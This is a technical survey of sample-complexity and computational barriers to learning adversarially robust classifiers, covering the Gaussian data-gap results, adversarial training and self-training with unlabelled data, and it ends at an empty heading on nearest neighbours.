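# Sample-Complexity and Computational Barriers to Learning Adversarially Robust Classifiers

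## What a robust classifier is and what could make one hard to learn

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs by the object they show or e-mails into spam and legitimate mail. It is adversarially robust if it keeps giving the right answer when somebody deliberately alters its input. Developers train a classifier on labelled examples and then measure how often it errs on new examples from the same source. A good score on that test is only weak evidence that the classifier will handle altered inputs correctly. Researchers first noticed the problem in spam filters and malware detectors, around 2004. It drew wide attention after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that image-recognition networks misclassified pictures with alterations that people could not see.

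An adversarial example is an input altered to cause a mistake. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, distinguish evasion attacks, in which the adversary changes inputs to a finished classifier, from poisoning attacks, in which the adversary tampers with the training data. Robustness here means resistance to evasion attacks, and the training data are assumed to be free of tampering. The theoretical question is whether learning a robust classifier requires more training examples or more computing time than learning a merely accurate one.

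### One altered photograph

The best-known adversarial example is a picture of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved every pixel value in the picture up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The altered copy looks the same as the original to a person. GoogLeNet, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture.

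Goodfellow and colleagues chose the direction of each change with one calculation. During training a network has a loss, a number that is high when its answer is wrong. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for each pixel, whether raising its value would push the loss up or down. Their "fast gradient sign method" moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

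altered input = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

Such small changes can do so much damage because their effects add up across many inputs. If a classifier sums its n inputs with weights of average size m, a worst-case change of ε per input shifts the sum by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so at ε = 0.007 the sum can move by roughly 1,000m. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum much less because its effects mostly cancel out.

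The effect occurs even in simple classifiers such as logistic regression, not only in deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the digits. When they changed each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it misclassified 99%, though people read digits altered by that much without difficulty.

### Standard error and robust error

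Write x for an input, y for its correct label and h for the classifier, and let the pairs (x, y) come from some probability distribution. The standard error of h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh, unaltered input:

standard error = Pr( h(x) ≠ y )

To define the robust error one must first say what the adversary may do. The perturbation set U(x) contains every altered version of x that the adversary may choose. For images the usual choice is the set of all images whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε. This is a convenience. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, puts it, such a set is "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". A photograph turned by a few degrees looks the same to a person and can lie far outside the set. The robust error is then

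robust error = Pr( some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y )

An input counts as an error if the classifier mislabels even one z in U(x). Robust error equals standard error when U(x) contains only x, and is at least as large whenever U(x) includes x. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Evaluators can't try every z on a real network, so they either run attacks, which can find only some of the failures, or compute certificates, which prove that no allowed change to a given input causes an error. Attacks therefore tend to overstate robust accuracy, while certificates give a lower bound on it.

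In a simple example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 for inputs of at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A classifier with its threshold at 0.5 has a standard error of zero. If an adversary can shift each input by up to 0.05, it can push every input within 0.05 of the threshold across it, so the robust error is 10%. No other classifier does better. For any x between 0.4 and 0.5, the inputs x and x + 0.1 have different labels, but the adversary can move both to their midpoint. The classifier gives only one answer there, so it gets at least one of the two wrong.

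### Adversarial training and its idealization

The standard defence is adversarial training: attack the model while it is still learning and train it on the altered inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a minimum over models of a maximum over perturbations. With θ for the model's parameters, it is

minimize over θ the average of ( maximum over z in U(x) of loss(θ, z, y) )

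The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attack's output. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent for the attack, which repeats the sign step above with small steps and, after each one, moves the result back into U(x) if it has left. The loss can have many separate peaks within U(x), so the method is not guaranteed to find the highest. They tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues took this as evidence that gradient attacks are unlikely to find much higher peaks, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

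Goodfellow and colleagues used the earlier, one-step form of adversarial training on a network for handwritten digits, and its error on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Those examples were generated by the same one-step method, so the result does not measure resistance to stronger attacks.

Theorists study an idealized version of adversarial training called robust empirical risk minimization (RERM). Given a class of classifiers, such as all neural networks of a given shape, RERM picks the one with the fewest robust errors on the training set. A robust error is a training example for which some allowed perturbation is misclassified. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, describe RERM as a formalization of adversarial training. It is idealized because it searches every perturbation set completely, finds the true minimum over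 the class, and counts mistakes where real training uses a smooth loss. If a theorem shows that RERM needs a lot of data, a better optimizer will not reduce that requirement. A theorem showing that RERM succeeds leaves open whether gradient descent on a real network would.

### Counting examples

Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error with high probability, with no limit on computing time. It is usually defined within the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, as the smallest number of examples with which some learning rule stays within an error tolerance α with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the data distribution. Here δ is the allowed failure probability. Results that hold for every distribution are called distribution-free.

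In the earlier example, numbers between 0 and 1 are labelled 1 if they lie above an unknown cut. Suppose the numbers can now follow any distribution. A simple learner places its cut at the smallest example labelled 1, so it errs only on inputs between the true cut and that example. After m examples, the chance that these inputs make up more than a fraction α of the distribution is at most (1 − α)^m. Therefore ln(1/δ)/α examples are enough to keep this chance at or below δ. For a 1% error with 95% confidence, that is about 300 examples.

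In a robust version of the same task, an adversary can shift each input by up to ε. Suppose the data leave a gap around the true cut wide enough that no shift carries an input across it. The learner now places its cut at the smallest example labelled 1, minus ε. Its robust errors are exactly the inputs labelled 1 that are smaller than any such example in the training data, so the calculation again gives 300 examples, and robustness requires no extra data in this task. It is much harder to determine whether this holds for richer classes and in many dimensions.

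The VC dimension measures the richness of a class as the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Cuts on a line have VC dimension 1 because a cut can give a single point either label, but it can never label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. Intervals, which label everything inside them 1, have VC dimension 2 because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. In ordinary learning, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to it.

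A theorem's scope also depends on whether the learner is proper, meaning it must return a classifier from the given class, or improper, meaning it may return any classifier. Suppose the class consists of intervals on a line, and a learner trains three of them, 0 to 10, 1 to 2 and 5 to 6, and predicts by majority vote. The majority labels the stretches 1 to 2 and 5 to 6 with a 1. Together these are not an interval, so the learner is improper. A class that is learnable in the ordinary sense can always be learned properly, but *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that some classes can be learned robustly only by an improper learner.

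The other distinction is whether the data are assumed to allow zero robust error. In the realizable setting, some classifier in the class achieves it, as in the task with a gap around the cut. The agnostic setting has no such assumption, and the learner only has to come within α of the lowest robust error in the class. Where the numbers are spread evenly and the adversary shifts them by 0.05, the best cut has a robust error of 10%, so at α = 1% a learner succeeds by reaching 11%. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved for both settings that, without assumptions about the distribution, robust learning of a class of finite VC dimension needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor.

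### Which label the prediction must match

So far an altered input has counted as an error when its prediction differs from the label of the original. There is another reading. If the change is large enough to turn a 3 into a real 7, the right answer for the altered picture is arguably "7". Write c for the function that gives the true label of every input. The two meanings are

original-label version: some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x)

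true-label version: some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z)

Papers also call the original-label version "constant-in-the-ball" or "corrupted-instance" risk, and the true-label version "exact-in-the-ball" or "error-region" risk. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) lists these names and notes that the original-label version is more widely used. One reason, given in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019), is that perturbed points usually come without labels, so nobody can measure the true-label version. Some papers switch between the two. For example, *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) compares the classifier's prediction with the label of the perturbed point in its introduction and with the original label in its formal definition.

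For tiny changes to pictures, the choice of definition hardly matters. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, show that if no allowed change alters the true label, any prediction that differs from the original label is a mistake. They also consider a third definition, common in early work, based only on whether the prediction changes. It agrees with the other two if no allowed change alters the true label and the classifier is right on all the unaltered inputs.

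When small changes to an input do alter its true label, the two definitions can give very different error rates. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity, where the label records whether the number of ones among certain bits of the input is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits switches the true label, so the true function has a robust error of 100% under the original-label definition and zero under the true-label definition. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that when the perturbation set includes every possible input, the best classifier is a constant under the first definition and the exact true function under the second.

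The original-label version can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that output "yes" only if every bit on a list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 4 bits, the learned rule lists those 4 and 96 others, and the inputs are random strings. The learned rule almost always outputs "no", and changing its output to "yes" takes about 50 bit flips on average, so it looks very stable by that measure. But an adversary needs at most 5 flips to reach an input where the correct output is "yes" and the learned rule still outputs "no".

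The choice of definition also determines what can be learned. For example, if one candidate rule copies the first bit of the input, another copies the second, and those two bits always agree in the data distribution, then no amount of data reveals which rule is the true one. Yet flipping one of the two bits makes the rules disagree, and any classifier is then wrong under one of them. So for at least one of the rules, the true-label robust error is 50% or more. Gourdeau and colleagues used this idea to show that, under the true-label version and without assumptions about the distribution, no non-trivial class of rules on strings of bits can be learned from a moderate amount of data, even against an adversary who flips a single bit. This does not contradict the theorem of Hanneke and Shaeiri, which uses the original label. The adversary in the two-bit example exploits regions where there are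 no data and therefore no labels to learn from, whereas under the original-label version the correct label in those regions is the label of the nearby data point.

### What could stand in the way

In 2018 the best defended network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, was right on fewer than half of the images under very small perturbations, while the best ordinary networks were right on more than 95% of unaltered ones. Bubeck and colleagues listed four possible reasons for gaps of this kind. A follow-up, which they wrote with a fourth author, Lee, added a fifth. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, set them out as five "possible worlds":

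- No robust classifier exists, however much data and computing time one has.
- A robust classifier exists, but no efficient program can compute its answers. Degwekar and colleagues built artificial tasks of this kind.
- An efficient robust classifier exists, but learning it takes too many examples. The standard illustration, by Schmidt and colleagues, is a pair of bell-shaped clouds of points that are easy to separate accurately and take far more data to separate robustly.
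- An efficient robust classifier exists and a moderate number of examples is enough to identify it, but the search takes too much computing. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task for which this holds for a broad family of algorithms.
- Nothing stands in the way except that nobody has yet found the right method.

The remedy depends on which of these is true. More data would help if the learner has too few examples, but would do little if the obstacle is computation. If no robust classifier exists, the only options are to restrict the adversary further or to accept more errors.

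Degwekar and colleagues warn that the division is coarse. "Efficient" means that running time grows no faster than some power of the input size, which can still be far too slow in practice, and "robust" means correct with some large constant probability. The answer can also change with the perturbation set. In the task with evenly spread numbers, no classifier can achieve a robust error below 10% when the adversary shifts inputs by 0.05, but with shifts of 0.005 the limit drops to 1%.

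### Arguments that no robust and accurate classifier exists

The main argument for impossibility rests on concentration of measure, which means that in many dimensions almost every point lies close to any set that is not tiny. Here, that set is the inputs on which the classifier errs. Diochnos and colleagues calculated the effect for random strings of n bits, using the true-label version. Any classifier with a 1% error will fail on half of all strings if the adversary may flip about 1.17·√n bits, and on 99% of them at twice that number. For strings of 10,000 bits, these are 117 and 234 flips. The hardest error set to reach is a ball, for example all strings with unusually few ones. The number of ones has a standard deviation of √n/2, and the lowest 1% of strings begins about 2.3 standard deviations below the average, so an average string has to move that far to reach the set. Fawzi and colleagues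 reached a similar conclusion for data that a smooth function generates from Gaussian noise.

A second argument is that robustness and accuracy conflict. For example, when the task is to compute the parity of random strings, the perfectly accurate classifier has an original-label robust error of 100%, while one that always answers "even" is wrong half the time but has a robust error of 50%. Diochnos and colleagues point out that this kind of conflict depends on how robust error is defined. Under the true-label definition, a perfectly accurate classifier has no robust errors.

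Both arguments are sound for the distributions they assume, but photographs probably don't follow those distributions. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that bounds of this type do not cover images or voices. The most direct reply comes from Bubeck and colleagues, who note that people seem to be robust classifiers, since a change too small to notice does not make a person mistake a panda for a gibbon. They infer that the function generating real images may be much less smooth than it would have to be for the bound of Fawzi and colleagues to be informative. Human vision does make mistakes, and some altered images may mislead people who see them only briefly, but its error rate is low. The failure of every network tried is also weaker evidence that robustness is impossible than it seems. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to tell points on one high-dimensional sphere from points on a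 larger one and found adversarial examples near most points, but Bubeck and colleagues note that a classifier that measures the distance from the centre solves the task robustly.

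## The extra data needed to separate two Gaussian classes robustly

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, gave the standard case of a task where a robust classifier exists but takes many examples to learn. One example is enough to learn an accurate classifier for this task, but learning a robust one takes a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of input coordinates. They proved this for every learning algorithm, even one with unlimited computing time.

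### Two clouds of points

Each input is a list of d numbers and has the label +1 or −1 with equal probability. Inputs labelled +1 scatter around an unknown centre θ, and inputs labelled −1 scatter around the opposite point, −θ. The scatter is Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, independent in every coordinate. For a label y,

x ~ N(yθ, σ²I)

where N stands for a Gaussian distribution, yθ is its centre, and σ²I means that every coordinate has variance σ² and no two are correlated. The learner knows all of this except θ. The adversary may change each coordinate of an input by at most ε.

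Schmidt and colleagues gave θ a length of √d, so that its entries have a typical size of 1, and let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4). With a million coordinates and σ = 20.7, the noise in each coordinate is about 20 times larger than the signal, so a single coordinate provides almost no information about the label. But a classifier can combine all the coordinates by outputting the sign of θ·x (the sum of the products of matching entries). The average input then lies 48 standard deviations on the correct side of the decision boundary, and an adversary with ε = 0.25 can reduce this to no less than 36. A nearly perfect robust classifier therefore exists, and the only difficulty is estimating θ.

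### Accuracy from one example

Multiplying an example by its label turns it into θ plus noise, whichever class it came from. The simplest learner averages these products over its n examples and uses the result as its weights w. For any weights, the standard error is

standard error = Q( w·θ / (σ‖w‖) )

where ‖w‖ is the length of w and Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds t. Q(0) is 50% and Q(2.33) is 1%.

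With a single example, w is θ plus noise of size σ in every coordinate. The noise mostly cancels in the product w·θ, which is about d, or one million, but not in the length of w, which is about σ√d, or 20,700. The noise in the classifier's total is σ times this length, or about 430,000. The product w·θ is 2.33 times this noise, so the standard classification error is 1%.

In general, the ratio is close to √d/σ², so one example is enough if and only if σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4). The learned weights are still a poor estimate of θ, pointing about 87 degrees away from it in the example. The classifier is accurate only because each of a million coordinates contributes a slight advantage.

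### Robustness from many examples

An adversary can exploit the noise in the weights. The most damaging change to an input moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, as in the fast gradient sign method, and lowers the total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, give the resulting formula:

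robust error = Q( (w·θ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖) )

In the example, the weights learned from one input have an average absolute size of about 16.5, nearly all of it noise. At ε = 0.25, the adversary can subtract 0.25 × 16.5 million, or about 4.1 million, from a total that averages one million. The adversary can therefore cause errors on practically every input, even though the classifier is right on 99% of unaltered inputs.

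Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in each weight to σ/√n and leaves the signal unchanged. The adversary's best attack subtracts about 0.8·ε·σ·d/√n, which falls below the signal d once n exceeds roughly 0.64·ε²σ². Since σ² is proportional to √d, the number of examples needed is proportional to ε²√d. In the example, about 30 examples bring the robust error below 1%.

Schmidt and colleagues proved a general guarantee of this kind for σ up to d^(1/4)/32. The average reaches a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability, from

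- one example, if ε is at most ¼·d^(−1/4);
- 64·ε²√d examples, if ε lies between that value and ¼.

With a million coordinates, one example is enough for ε up to about 0.008. At ε = 0.25, ε²√d is 62.5, and multiplying by the constant of 64 gives 4,000 examples. That constant is much larger than necessary, since about 30 examples were enough above at a much higher noise level.

### Why no algorithm can avoid the extra data

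Schmidt and colleagues showed that no method can reduce the number of examples that averaging needs by more than a factor of about log d. Their proof treats θ as random, with independent standard Gaussian entries, which gives it a length close to √d. An algorithm that does badly on average over θ must do badly on some particular values of θ.

The proof begins with what n examples reveal about θ. Write z̄ for the average of the examples after multiplication by their labels. By Bayes' rule, a learner that has seen the examples should regard θ as Gaussian with centre

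m = n/(n + σ²) · z̄

and variance σ²/(n + σ²) in each coordinate. When n is small compared with σ², the factor in front of z̄ is tiny and the variance is close to 1, its value before any data arrived. The learner still knows very little about any single entry.

Given the training data, a fresh input follows a Gaussian distribution centered at m if its label is +1 and at −m if its label is −1, with the same width in both cases. The vector m therefore contains all the information in the training data about how the classes differ.

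The adversary can erase that difference by subtracting m from every input labelled +1 and adding m to every input labelled −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero. A classifier that outputs +1 on a fraction p of this distribution is right on a fraction p of the positive inputs and 1 − p of the negative ones. These average to one half for any p, so every classifier has the same accuracy.

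This attack is allowed as long as no entry of m is larger than ε. The entries of m are Gaussian with standard deviation √(n/(n + σ²)), which is about √n/σ for small n. The largest of d such entries is around √(2 ln d) standard deviations from zero. So the adversary has enough room if √n/σ · √(2 ln d) is less than ε. With a safety margin, the condition becomes

n ≤ ε²σ² / (8 ln d)

For any n up to this limit, every algorithm has an average robust error of at least ½·(1 − 1/d). Since σ² is proportional to √d, the limit is a constant times ε²√d / log d. A learner never has to accept an error above one half, because a classifier that always gives the same answer is right on one of the two classes whatever the adversary does.

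The adversary in this proof needs only the training data, not θ or the classifier, and applies one fixed shift to each class. The same shift therefore works against every algorithm trained on those data. Schmidt and colleagues connect this with transferability, the observation that adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. The proof also covers a change in the data source that moves the two class centres by up to ε per coordinate, even if no adversary alters individual inputs.

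With a million coordinates, σ = 20.7 and ε = 0.25, the theorem's lower bound is about a quarter of an example, so it excludes nothing. The bound passes one example only at around 26 million coordinates. A sharper expression in the proof, without the safety margin, shows that no algorithm can get its average robust error below 40% from one example, but it gives no useful bound for two. The theorem mainly describes growth. As d increases, one example remains enough for accuracy, while the number needed for robustness increases without limit. This is compatible with the distribution-free result of Hanneke and Shaeiri, because the worst distributions in d dimensions already require about d examples for accuracy alone.

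### Binary inputs

Schmidt and colleagues also described a task that is about as easy to learn accurately as the Gaussian one and far easier to learn robustly. Its inputs are lists of d values, each +1 or −1. One class has the pattern θ and the other has −θ, and each coordinate of an input agrees with its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ. The bias τ can be as small as a constant times d^(−1/4). With a million coordinates and a bias of 0.039, each coordinate matches the pattern only about 54% of the time, but a classifier trained on a single example still has an error below 1% on unperturbed inputs.

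Linear classifiers are again vulnerable to an adversary. With θ itself as the weights, the total for an average input is 2τd, and the adversary can subtract εd from it. The classifier therefore fails on most inputs once ε is much above 2τ. Above 3τ, or 0.12 in this example, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, however much data the learner has. For smaller ε, learning a robust linear classifier requires at least about ε²d / log d examples. When ε is comparable to τ, this is on the order of √d / log d, the same as in the Gaussian task.

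One non-linear step removes the difficulty. Before classifying, the program replaces each coordinate with +1 if it is zero or more and with −1 otherwise. An adversary that moves coordinates by less than 1 cannot change any sign, so this thresholding restores the original input. The robust error then equals the standard error, and one example is enough for both. In the Gaussian task, thresholding does not remove the need for extra data, because the lower bound there also covers non-linear classifiers. Robustness can therefore require much more data in one task than in another, even when the two are equally easy without an adversary.

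### The 2018 experiments

The binary task resembles MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly close to pure black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on MNIST, its robust accuracy was about 90% on test images, close to its figure on the training set. On CIFAR-10, a large network fitted the training set almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%, then the best published figure, compared with a standard accuracy of 87%. Most of the resistance to attack that it learned on the training images did not carry over to new ones.

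To measure the effect of training set size more directly, the team trained networks on nested subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. For each subset size and attack strength, they recorded the best accuracy over several training settings. On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took considerably more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. SVHN was large enough to show both accuracies levelling off, standard accuracy well before robust accuracy.

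They also tested thresholding by replacing the first layer of the MNIST network with a fixed one that cuts off small pixel values. The network then needed far fewer images to become robust. Even with ordinary training, it came close to the best robustness then known for pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, the same layer made no significant difference. Both results agree with the theory.

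The subset experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem for the claim that robustness inherently takes more data, because they show only how much data one family of networks uses under one kind of training. A better method might learn more from the same images. Schmidt and colleagues noted that real images could avoid the Gaussian bound if they have less noise than the model assumes, or if the learner has prior knowledge about the classes, for example through the design of the network. The lower bound applies to an algorithm that must work for most values of θ, while an image classifier has to work only for the classes that exist.

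### Extra examples without labels

In practice, labels are often the expensive part of a dataset. Carmon and colleagues showed that in the Gaussian task the additional examples do not need any. Their method is self-training, an old technique with two stages:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples and use it to guess labels for the unlabelled inputs.
2. Train a second classifier on the unlabelled inputs with these guesses, called pseudo-labels.

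The method suits this problem because a few labelled examples are enough to train an accurate classifier, though an adversary can easily fool it. No adversary has altered the unlabelled inputs, so the classifier labels most of them correctly.

Wrong guesses do limited harm. A correctly labelled input contributes +θ to the second average and a wrongly labelled one contributes −θ, so the average is

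w = γθ + noise

where γ is the fraction of correct guesses minus the fraction of wrong ones. If a third of the guesses are wrong, γ is one third. The signal becomes shorter but keeps its direction, and the noise still shrinks as the number of inputs grows. To restore the original ratio of signal to noise, the noise has to be three times smaller, which takes nine times as many inputs. The proof has to deal with one complication, which is that the guesses depend on the noise in the inputs. But this dependence affects only one direction out of d, the direction of the first classifier's weights.

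Carmon and colleagues stated the result for a slightly more general task, in which n₀ labelled examples give a standard error of at most one third. They guarantee a robust error of 0.1% with either 4·ε²√(d·n₀) labelled examples, or n₀ labelled and 288·ε²√(d·n₀) unlabelled examples. The two totals grow in the same way with d and ε. Self-training removes the need to label most of the inputs but does not reduce their number.

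In a parallel study, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) proved that in the original setting of Schmidt and colleagues, one labelled example and a constant times ε²√d unlabelled ones are enough for a robust error of 1%. They also explained why something similar might hold for images. Robust error comes from mistakes on unaltered images and from predictions that change within the perturbation set. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was right on 87% of unaltered images and 46% of attacked ones, so most of its robust errors came from changed predictions, and checking for such changes does not require the correct label.

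Both teams tested how much the labels matter by withholding them from part of a dataset. The table gives robust accuracy on test images.

| Experiment | Labelled images only | With extra unlabelled images | With labels for the extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, SVHN, 73,000 labelled and 531,000 extra, ε = 4/255 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 4,000 labelled and 32,000 extra, ε = 8/255 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
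| Uesato and colleagues, SVHN, 1,000 labelled and 60,000 extra, ε = 0.01 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

In all three cases, unlabelled images gave at least nine tenths of the improvement that labelled images gave. The pseudo-labels did not have to be very accurate. When Uesato and colleagues corrupted half of them on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points.

Carmon and colleagues tried a harder test, improving on the full CIFAR-10 training set. They added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones, taking them from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was made. Robust accuracy rose to 62.5%, against 55.4% for the best earlier method, TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes changes in the prediction. Standard accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. The extra images improved robustness only in combination with robust training.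 With ordinary self-training on the same data, the network correctly classified 96.4% of unaltered images and none of the attacked ones. These robust accuracies were measured with gradient attacks, but Carmon and colleagues also found a gain of about 5 percentage points in certified accuracy for changes of up to 2/255.

Uesato and colleagues also improved on TRADES with pictures from the same collection, but part of their gain came from a larger network. Their best model, which had 106 layers, reached 56.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they knew, compared with 52.6% for TRADES. With a 34-layer network like the one used for TRADES, the gain was only 0.8 points under this attack and 5.1 points under a weaker one.

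Most of the web collection shows things that are not in CIFAR-10, so both teams selected suitable images with a classifier trained on labelled data. Uesato and colleagues also kept only images found by web searches for the names of the CIFAR-10 classes, which is a weak form of labelling. When they went from 200,000 images to 500,000, robust accuracy fell, which they attributed to the larger share of unsuitable images. The theory predicts such an effect. Carmon and colleagues calculated that if only a fraction α of the unlabelled inputs belongs to the task, the learner needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs as before. At α = ½, that means twice as many relevant inputs and four times as many in total. Later researchers generated additional training images instead of searching for them.

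### Other perturbation sets and other noise

The results so far concern an adversary that can change every coordinate by up to ε, and noise equally strong in all coordinates. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives the best possible robust classifier for two Gaussian classes under more general conditions. The noise may be stronger in some directions than in others, provided it is the same for both classes. The perturbation set may be any closed, convex set that is symmetric about the input, such as all changes up to a given length.

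Their method generalizes the midpoint argument for a threshold on a line. It pairs inputs of one class with inputs of the other that the adversary can move to the same point, and every such pairing gives a lower bound on the robust error. For two Gaussian classes, the best pairing corresponds to an attack that shifts each class as a whole towards the other, using the allowed shift that makes the two hardest to tell apart. An ordinary linear classifier for the shifted classes achieves exactly this pairing's lower bound, so both the attack and the classifier are optimal.

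When the adversary can change each coordinate by ε and the noise is equal everywhere, each optimal weight is the corresponding entry of the centre, moved towards zero by ε. Entries smaller than ε in magnitude get a weight of zero, so the classifier ignores any coordinate whose signal the adversary can cancel. Applying this rule to m, the learner's estimate of θ, reduces the number of examples needed in the million-coordinate task from about 30 to about 16, and no algorithm can do better on average over θ.

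*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives an example of how much the minimum error under attack depends on the way the signal is spread across coordinates. Two tasks both have noise of size 1 and a centre of length 6. The first spreads the signal equally, so each entry of the centre is 6/√d, while the second puts it all in one coordinate. Without an adversary, both have a minimum error of about one in a billion. An adversary that can change each coordinate by 6/√d can cancel the whole signal in the first task, so no classifier does better than guessing. The same adversary hardly changes the minimum error in the second task when d is large.

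Dan and colleagues measure difficulty by the distance r that remains between the two centres after the adversary's best shift, in units of the noise. The minimum robust error is Q(r/2). They proved that, with n examples, the best learner exceeds this minimum by an amount of order

e^(−r²/8) · d/n

up to less important factors. Ordinary learning follows the same formula with the original distance between the centres. Robustly separating two Gaussian classes is therefore about as hard as accurately separating the same classes after the adversary has pushed them together. The learner that achieves this rate estimates the centre and the noise from the data and then computes the optimal weights for those estimates. The plain average used by Schmidt and colleagues does not achieve it in general. With more and more data it approaches the best standard classifier, which can differ from the best robust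 one, and its robust error then stays above the minimum.

Suppose the noise has size 1, the centre has length L, and an adversary can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. The formula then gives an error above the minimum that is about e^(εL − ε²/2) times as large as in ordinary learning. For L = 6, this factor is 1.8 at ε = 0.1 and about 245 at ε = 1. Because the error above the minimum falls in proportion to 1/n, reducing it to a given level takes more examples by the same factor. The larger factor partly reflects how easy the ordinary task is, since its minimum error at L = 6 is about one in a billion.

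These rates apply when a learner has plenty of data. The method of Dan and colleagues estimates the noise in all directions, which takes more than d examples. The gap that Schmidt and colleagues found lies between one example and about √d, far too few for such estimates.

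## How large the data gap can be

In the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one takes about √d examples, where d is the number of coordinates. In other tasks the gap is exponential in d. Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed a family of such tasks in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. A perfect robust classifier exists for these tasks, and a one-line rule is perfectly accurate on unperturbed inputs, but no learner does much better than guessing under attack until it has seen a sizeable share of all possible inputs.

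### A task that gives the label twice

Each input has d − 1 large coordinates and one tiny one. The large coordinates are +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other. A function φ assigns a label, +1 or −1, to every pattern of large coordinates, and it may be any such function. The tiny coordinate repeats the label at a small scale δ, for example 0.001:

label = φ(large coordinates)

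tiny coordinate = δ · label

Accuracy requires no training data at all. The sign of the tiny coordinate is the correct label on every unaltered input, whatever φ is.

An adversary that can move an input by a distance of δ can remove this clue by setting the tiny coordinate to zero. The large coordinates still determine the label, so a perfect robust classifier exists for every φ. It rounds each large coordinate to +1 or −1 and uses φ to look up the label. It stays correct when the adversary moves the input by any distance below 1, which is nearly a thousand times δ.

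The difficulty is learning φ. Prach and Lampert average over all possible functions, which amounts to tossing a coin for the label of each of the 2^(d−1) patterns. Once the adversary has erased the tiny coordinate, a learner can know the label only if the same pattern occurred in its training data. For any other pattern the label is a fresh coin toss, and every guess is right half the time. Since n examples cover at most n patterns,

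average robust error ≥ ½ · (1 − n/2^(d−1)) = ½ − n/2^d

If d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7, then 2^d is at least 128n, so the robust error is above 49%.

For a million examples, log₂ n is 19.9, so d is 27. The 26 large coordinates have about 67 million patterns, and the training data cover at most 1.5% of them. A learner can do no better than memorize the label of each pattern it sees, so no learner has an average robust accuracy above 50.7%. To reach 99%, a learner must see 98% of the patterns, which takes about 260 million random examples. Each additional coordinate doubles the number of examples needed.

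The bound is an average over φ, so a learner can still do well on particular functions. For example, a learner that tries simple rules first will succeed quickly if φ is simple. The exponential gap therefore depends on the large coordinates having no regularity a learner could exploit, which is a strong assumption for data such as photographs.

The theorem is compatible with Hanneke and Shaeiri's result that, for the worst-case distribution, robustness increases the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor. The class of all functions of d − 1 signs has VC dimension 2^(d−1), so accuracy alone takes about that many examples for some distributions, including the one in this task with the tiny coordinate removed.

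### An upper bound from nearest neighbours

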